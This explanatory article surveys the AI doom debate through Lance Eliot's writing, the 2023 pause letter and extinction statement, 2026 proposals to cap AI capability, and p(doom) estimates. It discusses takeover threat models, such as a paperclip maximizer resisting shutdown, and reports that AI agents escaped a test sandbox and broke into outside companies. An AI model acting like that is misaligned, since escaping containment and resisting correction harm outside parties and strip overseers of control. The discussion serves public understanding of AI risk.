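# Lance Eliot on AI doomers, p(doom) and existential risk from AI

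## Lance Eliot and the dispute between AI doomers and accelerationists

Lance Eliot is a consultant on artificial intelligence (AI) and a *Forbes* columnist who writes mainly about the ethics and law of AI. He has also written about whether machines that outthink humans would destroy humanity or greatly improve its prospects, a question that divides people who build and study the technology. "AI doomer" is a common and often disparaging label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. An "AI accelerationist" wants companies to develop AI faster because they expect its benefits to outweigh its dangers. The argument reached a wide public in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments and hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers had already raised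 the same concern in 2014, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

According to Eliot's author note in the National Law Review, his *Forbes* column has drawn more than 8.1 million views, and he advises law firms on AI through his company, Techbrium. Before that, by the same account, he was a technology executive, a venture capitalist, a partner in a consulting firm and a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory. He has also held a fellowship at Stanford.

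Eliot writes for general business readers and for lawyers. Thinkers360, a directory of consultants and speakers, lists 25 of his *Forbes* columns from March to June 2022. Every title mentions self-driving cars, and the subjects are mostly practical, such as biased algorithms, audits and AI for children. The column closest to the doom dispute is about the "AI confinement problem", the difficulty of keeping a capable system inside the limits its makers set, which Eliot calls vexing. He has taken a cooler tone with lawyers. His author page on Global Legal Post, a legal news site, summarizes a February 2022 article in which he tells them that people often exaggerate AI's powers, but that lawyers can gain by embracing it.

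The views on superintelligence credited to Eliot below come from his academic paper *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), not from the *Forbes* column. In it he asks whether AI might one day remove all uncertainty from the law, beginning with a long discussion of the wider hopes and fears about machine intelligence. He wrote it two years before ChatGPT, so he does not refer to the two camps by their present names, but he does address many of their arguments.

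### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who talk about AI "doom" do not always mean that everybody dies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization as the usual meanings. A collapse from which people fully recovered would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

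Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability across those tasks. Eliot calls the threshold "the Singularity", a term he found writers using for three different events: AI reaching human intelligence, AI surpassing it, or AI beginning to generate further intelligence by itself.

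Eliot thinks the arrival of human-level AI is enough to worry or hope about. He argues that people could copy such an AI and spread it across the globe, which nobody can do with a human mind. This point deserves more weight than he gives it, because a million copies of one competent researcher, working without sleep, could outdo most human institutions even if no single copy outthought a person. He is more sceptical about superintelligence as a concept, because nobody has supplied criteria for it and an observer might mistake a human-level machine for a superintelligent one. His scale for AI in legal reasoning runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 6 (superhuman), and he describes the top level as a placeholder for something that might never occur.

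### The doomer case

The case begins with the claim that superintelligence is possible. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength, and nothing known about the brain suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. Eliot reports the opposing view that no intelligence can exceed that of humans, so machines could at most match it. His own point about copying would still apply in that case.

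Doomers then argue that such a machine's goals may differ from ours. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its goals in directly. A system could therefore behave well in training while pursuing any of several goals. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of making a system's goals match what its makers intend.

Finally, people may be unable to correct the mistake. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination could take control of resources and institutions. Human preferences would then stop mattering, "not because the system is hostile" but because nobody could enforce them. One of the essay's historical comparisons is the British colonization of Australia, which supports the claim that if one side becomes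 far more capable, the wishes of the weaker side may count for little. It is weaker support for the claim that AI would gain such an advantage, since the colonists arrived with ships and guns, while an AI starts out on computers that people own and can switch off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold the most severe version of the doomer view. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, they regard catastrophe as inevitable unless researchers solve alignment before anyone creates superintelligence. The order matters because a machine that can resist correction leaves its makers no second attempt. Others have a similar fear but don't assume the catastrophe would be sudden. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*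 expects AI to surpass humans in all areas in roughly five years unless the current course changes. This expert thinks extinction could then come quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually, as humans lose their influence, and that such an outcome may be more likely than not.

### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists start from the benefits of AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Eliot presents this alongside the fears about AI, and reports the belief that superintelligence might save humanity by solving its gravest problems. Messer (2026) is no less optimistic, promising "the most magical age in human history" in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in *Fortune*. Some people who take the danger seriously also see the potential for gains on that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025),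 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a century of progress compressed into a decade, and list abundance alongside AI takeover among the challenges to prepare for.

If the benefits are that large, delaying AI does harm. People die every year of diseases that faster science might cure, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued since 2023 that slowing AI causes deaths. A company or country that stops may also let a rival take the lead. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, points to a bias in how people weigh these risks. AI scientists and investors can easily picture losing to a competitor but struggle to picture a superintelligence subjugating humanity, because no such machine exists yet.

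Accelerationists are also confident that people can fix problems along the way. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and accelerationists expect AI to become safer in the same way, with each generation of systems exposing its faults while they are still small. The two sides disagree about whether this will work for AI. Trial and error works when people notice the errors and survive them. A doomer can accept the history of engineering and still reply that the method would fail with a system able to hide its faults until nobody could stop it. The accelerationist's best answer is that no system will be that much more capable than the one before it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI will advance.

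Messer dismisses the doomers by telling readers that everyone who sells the story of humanity's death "is selling you something". This charge is about motives, so it applies equally to people who sell AI and doesn't rebut any step of the doomers' argument.

### Why the labels mislead

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all given fairly high odds of an existential catastrophe from AI, about 10 to 25 percent according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and all three have kept building it. Someone might well call them doomers based on their beliefs, but not based on their work.

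Doomers as a group are not hostile to technology either. In the podcast episode *The AI Doomers*, the host and a guest discuss the common origin of doomers and accelerationists. Yudkowsky, for example, belonged to the transhumanist movement in the late 1990s, which welcomes technology that extends human powers, and he wanted to hasten superintelligence. He later changed his mind only about superintelligence.

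Others, such as the programmer George Hotz, fit neither label. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he says he once believed in a sudden AI takeoff but gave up the idea after trying to ship hardware. But he also thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machine and human, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, which many doomers would count as doom.

People's views of what AI is may separate them better than the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" do. *The Economics of p(doom)* draws on work by a researcher named Field, who found two camps among AI experts. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks catastrophe unlikely, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and thinks catastrophe likely. Field also traced part of the disagreement to differences in the experts' exposure to the main safety arguments. Eliot's chart of possible legal futures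 has a similar axis, running from human control of legal automation to control by the AI, and he does not predict which end the law will reach.

Some critics think doomers and accelerationists tell the same basic story. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the stages of an apocalyptic prophecy, in which a crisis is followed by a last-minute rescue and then utopia, and gives religious and secular versions. The resemblance may help explain why both camps' stories hold people's attention, but it has no bearing on whether either is true.

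### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the best-known illustration of the doomer case. Information Matters' *Can AI Hopes Beat AI Horrors and Live Up to AI Hypes* (2023) quotes his description of an AI "whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible". Such a machine would have reasons to get rid of people even if it didn't hate them. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and their bodies contain atoms that it could use. Almost any other goal without a limit would also give a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

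Information Matters compares Bostrom's thought experiment with a widely repeated story about a simulated military drone that attacked its operator because the operator was keeping it from its target. The US Air Force colonel who told the story later said nobody had run the simulation. The story was another thought experiment, so it adds no evidence to Bostrom's.

In Eliot's retelling, humanity asks an advanced AI for paperclips and it uses up all of the earth's production capacity to make them. In what he calls the "exceptionally sorrowful versions", it also kills the humans who get in its way. Eliot asks why a superintelligence would be dimwitted enough to do this, a problem he calls the "Singularity Paradox", using a term from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He advises readers to be skeptical of doomsday scenarios because their inventors grant the machine superior intelligence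 and then have it behave stupidly.

This objection, which many people find persuasive, misses Bostrom's point. The maximizer may understand that its makers wanted a modest supply of paperclips, but its only goal is to make as many as possible. The objection works only if high intelligence brings decent goals with it, and Eliot offers no argument that it does. Yampolskiy is also an awkward source of support for Eliot. In the passage Eliot quotes, Yampolskiy presents the paradox as the main reason many researchers give for thinking humanity might be in danger, and *The Economics of p(doom)* places him among the people who consider doom almost certain.

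Eliot's objection holds against a cruder scenario, in which the machine misreads an instruction. An AI that follows ordinary language is unlikely to take an order for office supplies as a command to turn the planet into them. The harder problem is an unstated goal that training instilled by accident.

### The intelligence explosion and its timing

The time people would have to notice a bad goal depends partly on the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would design better machines than humans can, and those would design better ones still. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us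 how to keep it under control. Eliot's quotation leaves out this proviso, which doomers doubt would be met.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but not at any particular speed. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the entire series fits inside two years. If every doubling takes twelve months, the result is ordinary exponential growth, and if each takes longer than the last, progress slows.

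geohot offers a reason to think the intervals cannot keep shrinking. A factory needs three months to make a chip, suppliers send the wrong parts, and no amount of machine thought makes a cargo ship sail faster. If every round of improvement needed new chips, no round could take less than three months. But some rounds would not need them. Better software can run on chips that already exist, and the argument has much less force there.

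Eliot holds that nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion is possible, what level of intelligence would set it off or where it would stop. He allows for a mild version in which intelligence "oozes" instead of bursting. He also compares the fear to atomic scientists' worry that a bomb might start a fire across the globe. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not ignite, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Eliot also borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of "defeaters", things that could prevent the process: disasters, disinclination, or a deliberate decision to block the research.

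Many researchers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously even before the latest advances. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* cites a 2023 survey in which 53 percent of the machine learning researchers who answered thought one was at least 50 percent likely. The survey defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

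Eliot does not give a year for the Singularity. He contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that it is near, with a writer named Walsh, who thought it might never be. "We do not know that it will happen," Eliot writes, nor that it will not. He considers it worth thinking about because its effects on society would be so large.

That was August 2020, and by late 2026 some experts expected much shorter timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the military news site Defense One, reported experts who say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research and potentially creates a runaway loop. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again*, written in September, rejected the idea that AI would "launch" in the following six months. Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, suggests that superintelligence has in a sense been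 under way since people began writing 10,000 years ago, and regards elections, inequality and sustainability as the pressing dangers. Both forecasts could be right about timing, since Bryson's six months end in March 2027 and superintelligence could arrive later that year. But Bryson and the experts Croxton cites disagree about whether to expect a distinct event at all, a question Eliot also left open.

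## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

People who feared that AI would outgrow human control made two public appeals in the spring of 2023, ten weeks apart. The pause letter called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The extinction statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it named no policy. A person could support either one and reject the other. Someone worried about misinformation and lost jobs might want a pause without believing that AI could kill everyone, and someone who feared extinction might still think a six-month halt useless.

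Eliot's paper on the legal singularity dates from 2020, so it contains no opinion on either document. In the most relevant passage, he mentions a deliberate decision to block the research as one thing that could prevent an intelligence explosion, but he does not recommend it.

### The letter's argument

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and by May 5 the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also called for the pause to be "verifiable" and for governments to impose one if the companies refused.

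The signatories of the pause letter argued that AI able to compete with humans could do profound harm, so people should plan for it with great care. They thought nobody was doing this because the laboratories were racing each other, and concluded that the laboratories should stop together and use the time to agree on safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that the companies would themselves like a pause but feel competitive pressure to carry on. The case for a joint pause depends heavily on this premise, because a joint promise helps only companies that would rather not race.

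The institute also made clear that the request was narrow. Companies could keep selling existing products and doing most of their research. That made the pause easier to accept, but it also let a laboratory spend the six months buying chips and designing a larger training run.

### Would a pause have worked?

The institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it hoped a pause would get the companies talking and build political will. Its precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the conference they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the others safely. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop and then restart under rules, but it is weaker evidence that companies with investors to satisfy and products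 to sell can do the same.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on March 29 that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but his concern was AI smarter than humans. He warned that the key thresholds on the way there might not be obvious, which is a problem for any pause that starts at a chosen model. GPT-4 was a convenient limit because it was the strongest system on the market, but nobody had shown that danger began just beyond it.

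Many critics worried that rivals would catch up during a pause. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first reply is hard to reconcile with the admission that the real work would take longer, since a pause long enough to finish the rules would have given rivals their chance. The second reply is better, but it would persuade only rivals who already believe the danger is real.

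The letter gave no method for checking that laboratories had stopped. The FAQ suggests that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it describes as a good proxy for a system's power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the idea much further and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

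Large training runs need many specialized chips, which inspectors could count. But a fixed cap on computation would limit AI abilities less over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the old limit can produce what once took eight times as much computation. According to the proposal's own summary, advances in AI could undermine it. An inspector would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and the parties would have to keep agreeing to the reductions.

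### After the letter

The companies did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". Aguirre had more praise for governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. The letter may have helped, but the European law was in draft before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT had given politicians plenty of reason to take an interest.

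The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn signed the letter without counting on a halt. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how the public responded, and he was delighted with the result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained that there had been talk and photo opportunities but not enough action.

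Aguirre also argued that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 effectively shut down the growth of American nuclear power, and that a comparable AI disaster could deprive people of AI's benefits. This is a good reason for accelerationists, and anyone else who wants those benefits, to accept safety rules. It is a weaker reason to accept a pause, since regulators can set standards while the industry keeps running.

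### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published a one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023, declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran laboratories that the March letter had asked to stop.

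The statement was deliberately short. In a preamble quoted in AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts*, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up discussion. A longer text would have given signatories more to disagree about.

The extinction statement needs only two premises: that AI has some real chance of causing human extinction, and that a danger of that size deserves the kind of effort the world gives to pandemics and nuclear war, even if it is far from certain. These premises don't imply any particular course of action, so a signatory could favour a ban, a research programme or faster work by a careful company. Goudarzi asked signatories who favour the last option why they keep improving a technology that frightens them so much.

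The security expert Bruce Schneier regretted signing the extinction statement almost at once. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted on June 1, he explained that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar", but the headlines were about extinction. The list of signatories is therefore not a reliable poll of belief in extinction risk, since at least one of them did not believe in it.

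### Should extinction come before present harms?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the most careful reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the same day as the statement. They accept that AI may have become more likely to wipe out humanity. They object to the word "priority", which they take to mean a problem that is both important and urgent. They think other AI risks, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom, are as important and much more urgent.

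They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, they say, the harms people already suffer should come first.

The dilemma leaves out a case that many signatories probably had in mind, in which the danger is years away but safeguards also take years to build. If dangerous AI were twenty years away and safeguards took twenty-five, the work would already be late. Urgency depends on the gap between those two numbers, and both were unknown in 2023. In July 2025, Brookings made a similar case for putting present harms first, on the grounds that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of a human technician. That reason no longer holds. By November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,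 was calling for a "speed limit" on AI because it might soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement.

Lazar and colleagues make a stronger case about human misuse. They argue that a "rogue human" using AI could cause any given harm far earlier than a rogue machine, and that the statement's wording draws attention away from this. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, seems to have had human misuse in mind too, though readers could not have known this from the statement alone. His examples in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) include people using AI to create bioweapons.

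They also distrust the motives behind the industry's warnings and the likely effects. Company leaders who warn about rogue AI may end up with regulations that entrench their own power. The linguist Emily Bender more bluntly accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. This may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain why academics with nothing to sell signed, and it doesn't change how large the risk is.

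The Future of Life Institute had already answered the complaint about present harms in its FAQ, where it called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and listed its own work on AI discrimination, liability and autonomous weapons. The institute is right that both sets of problems can be real, but its answer understates how much they compete for money and political attention. Some measures, such as independent audits of powerful systems, would help with both.

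### Limits on capability in 2026

By 2026 the laboratories were asking for restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI researchers wanted governments to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That same month OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 2023 letter tried to solve the same prisoner's dilemma, in which every laboratory may be safer if all slow down, but each loses ground if it slows down alone.

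On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. First, laboratories should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. OpenAI added that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

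Their reasoning goes beyond the usual worry about machines with bad goals. According to a passage quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, even perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not remove the need for limits.

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, which would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. OpenAI's proposal improves on this by keeping a limit in place until safeguards exist. But OpenAI named no first limit, inspector or penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh on the principle but fair to the current proposal, which sets no limit a company could break.

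OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its "loss" is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Unlike a cap on computation, this limit would not loosen merely because companies learned to train more efficiently.

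Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses the second, reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would stop it first, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

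Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

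Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts we can assume that the leading companies' models behave the same way, but if they do, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once the limit applied.

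Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted every leading laboratory to stop for about four times as long as the six-week delay.

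## What p(doom) measures, and whether uncertainty supports a middle position

"p(doom)" is a person's estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. It is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. A weather forecaster can check a 30 percent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on hundreds of days with that forecast, but nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence to check p(doom) against.

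A p(doom) means little unless the person giving it explains what counts as doom, by when, and what the estimate is conditional on. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, imagines a future in which a well-meaning superintelligence gradually takes over every real decision. Robins is a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain, so this future "seems…fine" to him. Many people would call it doom because humans would have permanently lost control.

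The time limit can matter just as much. In *Living with a 50% P(doom)*, Shapira describes the risk of nuclear war as about 1 percent a year. If that risk stayed steady, the chance of a nuclear war within fifty years would be about 40 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose someone estimates the chance that a superintelligence wipes out humanity by 2100. In this invented example, they put the chance that people build one by then at 0.8, that its goals are harmful at 0.3 and that nobody can stop it at 0.4. Multiplying these gives 0.096, or about 10 percent. A more sceptical person might choose 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 1 percent. The two people differ by no more than a factor of three on any single question, but their final estimates differ almost tenfold.

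Each number after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. The 0.4 is the chance that people fail to stop a machine that is already superintelligent and has harmful goals. Someone who writes down 0.01 because they are thinking of today's chatbots, which their owners can switch off, has answered a different question. People can also report the final result with or without a condition. The first person could truthfully give a p(doom) of 12 percent if superintelligence is built, or 10 percent overall.

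A sceptical column in Scientific American objects that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of events, and that failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. This is a fair warning against trusting vivid stories, since every added detail makes a story less likely. But the multiplication above covers only one route to disaster. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would be another, with its own steps. Four independent routes with a 1 percent chance each would give a total risk of almost 4 percent.

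### Recent estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, tweeted that AI could kill all humans, and gave a numerical estimate. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) discusses the tweet alongside a more tentative figure from Geoffrey Hinton, and reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chances of various AI disasters. In October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports a warning that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November.

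| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date attached | About 50% |
| Shapira | AI kills all humans | Within our lifetimes | About 50% |
| Shapira | Doom after a sudden AI takeoff | Next year or two | About 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | No date attached | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
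| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | Below 0.5% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2050 | Below 5% |

Most of these estimates are hard to compare because an AI takeover might leave people alive, and "high" could mean 20 or 80 percent. Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

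Hubinger and the automated forecasters do contradict each other, though, and a better definition of doom would not settle their disagreement. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity before 2050 below 5 percent. But the second event must be at least as likely as the first, because if AI killed everyone within ten years, it would also have killed a tenth of humanity before 2050.

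Shapira's two figures are compatible only if the risk falls sharply after the next few years. At a steady 10 percent a year, the cumulative risk would pass the lifetime figure of 50 percent within seven years, and even at 10 percent every two years it would do so within fourteen.

Robins's estimate shows how much judgment goes into an exact-looking number. He worked through Shapira's "Doom Train", eleven claims that contradict the doomers' story, and assigned probabilities where he could. He gave a 15 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040, a date he called "totally arbitrary", and a 20 percent chance that people would find a workable way to align superintelligence. According to his follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the claims together implied a p(doom) of about 37.5 percent. This seemed far too high to him, so he reduced it to allow for biases and factors missing from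 the model. The follow-up gives the result as 3.38 percent, but the first article's title gives it as 2.76 percent.

The final adjustment changed the answer elevenfold, so Robins's sense of what was plausible affected the result more than any of his eleven probabilities. The exercise is still useful because he published his reasoning, which lets readers see where they disagree with him and what changes his mind. For example, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from about 60 percent to 40 after Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence of misaligned behaviour in existing models.

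### Objections to the numbers

Harford mainly objects that nobody can score a forecast of extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making experts define an event, set a deadline and wait, but this method doesn't work if the event kills everyone who could score the forecast. Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which partly avoids this problem by including forecasts that people can check, of smaller disasters starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. But a forecaster could be very good at predicting AI-assisted fraud and still know nothing about AI takeover, so a good record on small disasters would be only modest evidence of skill at forecasting the largest.

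Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the machines would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed laptops and game consoles. A p(doom) figure alone has the same weakness, because two people who both answer 10 percent may fear different events and want different safeguards.

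The computer scientist Ben Recht is more hostile. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that charts and simulations give prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity". His precedents include Paul Ehrlich's prediction that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and the computer model that later made similar fears look scientific. Recht draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that experts shut down debate when they turn a political choice into a technical one, because the people affected no longer get a say. Recht's argument is a good reason not to treat anyone's p(doom) as a finding, but it has less force against somebody like Robins, who states assumptions in plain English that any reader can challenge.

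Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read story of rapid AI progress, "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what executives and engineers already intend to build. If he is right, the scenarios become more believable as predictions of what AI will be able to do, since companies with trillions of dollars often achieve at least part of what they plan. But p(doom) would then depend on choices people have not yet made, so it would not be a fixed fact about the future.

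The best reply to both critics is that decisions need some estimate. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as though the risk were negligible, even if no minister has named a figure. But the estimate can be rough. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a fifth and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. The measure is worth having if the risk is above 0.5 percent, because a fifth of 0.5 percent is one thousandth. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both want it. If the measure cost twenty times as much, the threshold would rise to 10 percent and they would disagree.

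### The middle position

In his 2020 paper, Eliot discusses the Singularity and extinction without putting a probability on either. He gives a reason to be wary of such figures, writing that expertise is a worthwhile basis for prediction but that scientists have often been wildly wrong about the future. He also reports that many AI researchers think the usual timelines depend on breakthroughs nobody has yet made. Still, he is pleased that the AI community worries about the Singularity, because critics often accuse technologists of ignoring the "Frankenstein-like potential outcomes" of their work.

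This is close to the first step of a middle position between doomers and accelerationists. The full position is that nobody has established either doom or safety, that even a small chance of extinction can justify precautions, and that people should therefore act without claiming certainty. Eliot recommends only that people think about the Singularity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a risk with such a high impact deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely, though precautions may require more money and effort than discussion does.

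The middle position still requires a rough p(doom) and a view about how bad extinction would be, even though it was meant to avoid false precision. Both affect how small a chance of extinction is enough to justify caution. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight deaths, and few people would delay a useful medicine for that. Someone who also counts all the generations that would never be born will get a much larger figure.

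Precaution may also lead to deaths, as accelerationists point out. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the doomers' argument becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, for example, but it could also help scientists develop a vaccine against it. This is a strong argument against giving up AI permanently, but a weaker one against developing it more slowly. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them. Waiting a year would then add 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the extra year of research cuts the risk from AI from 5 percent to 4.8 percent, waiting is still safer.

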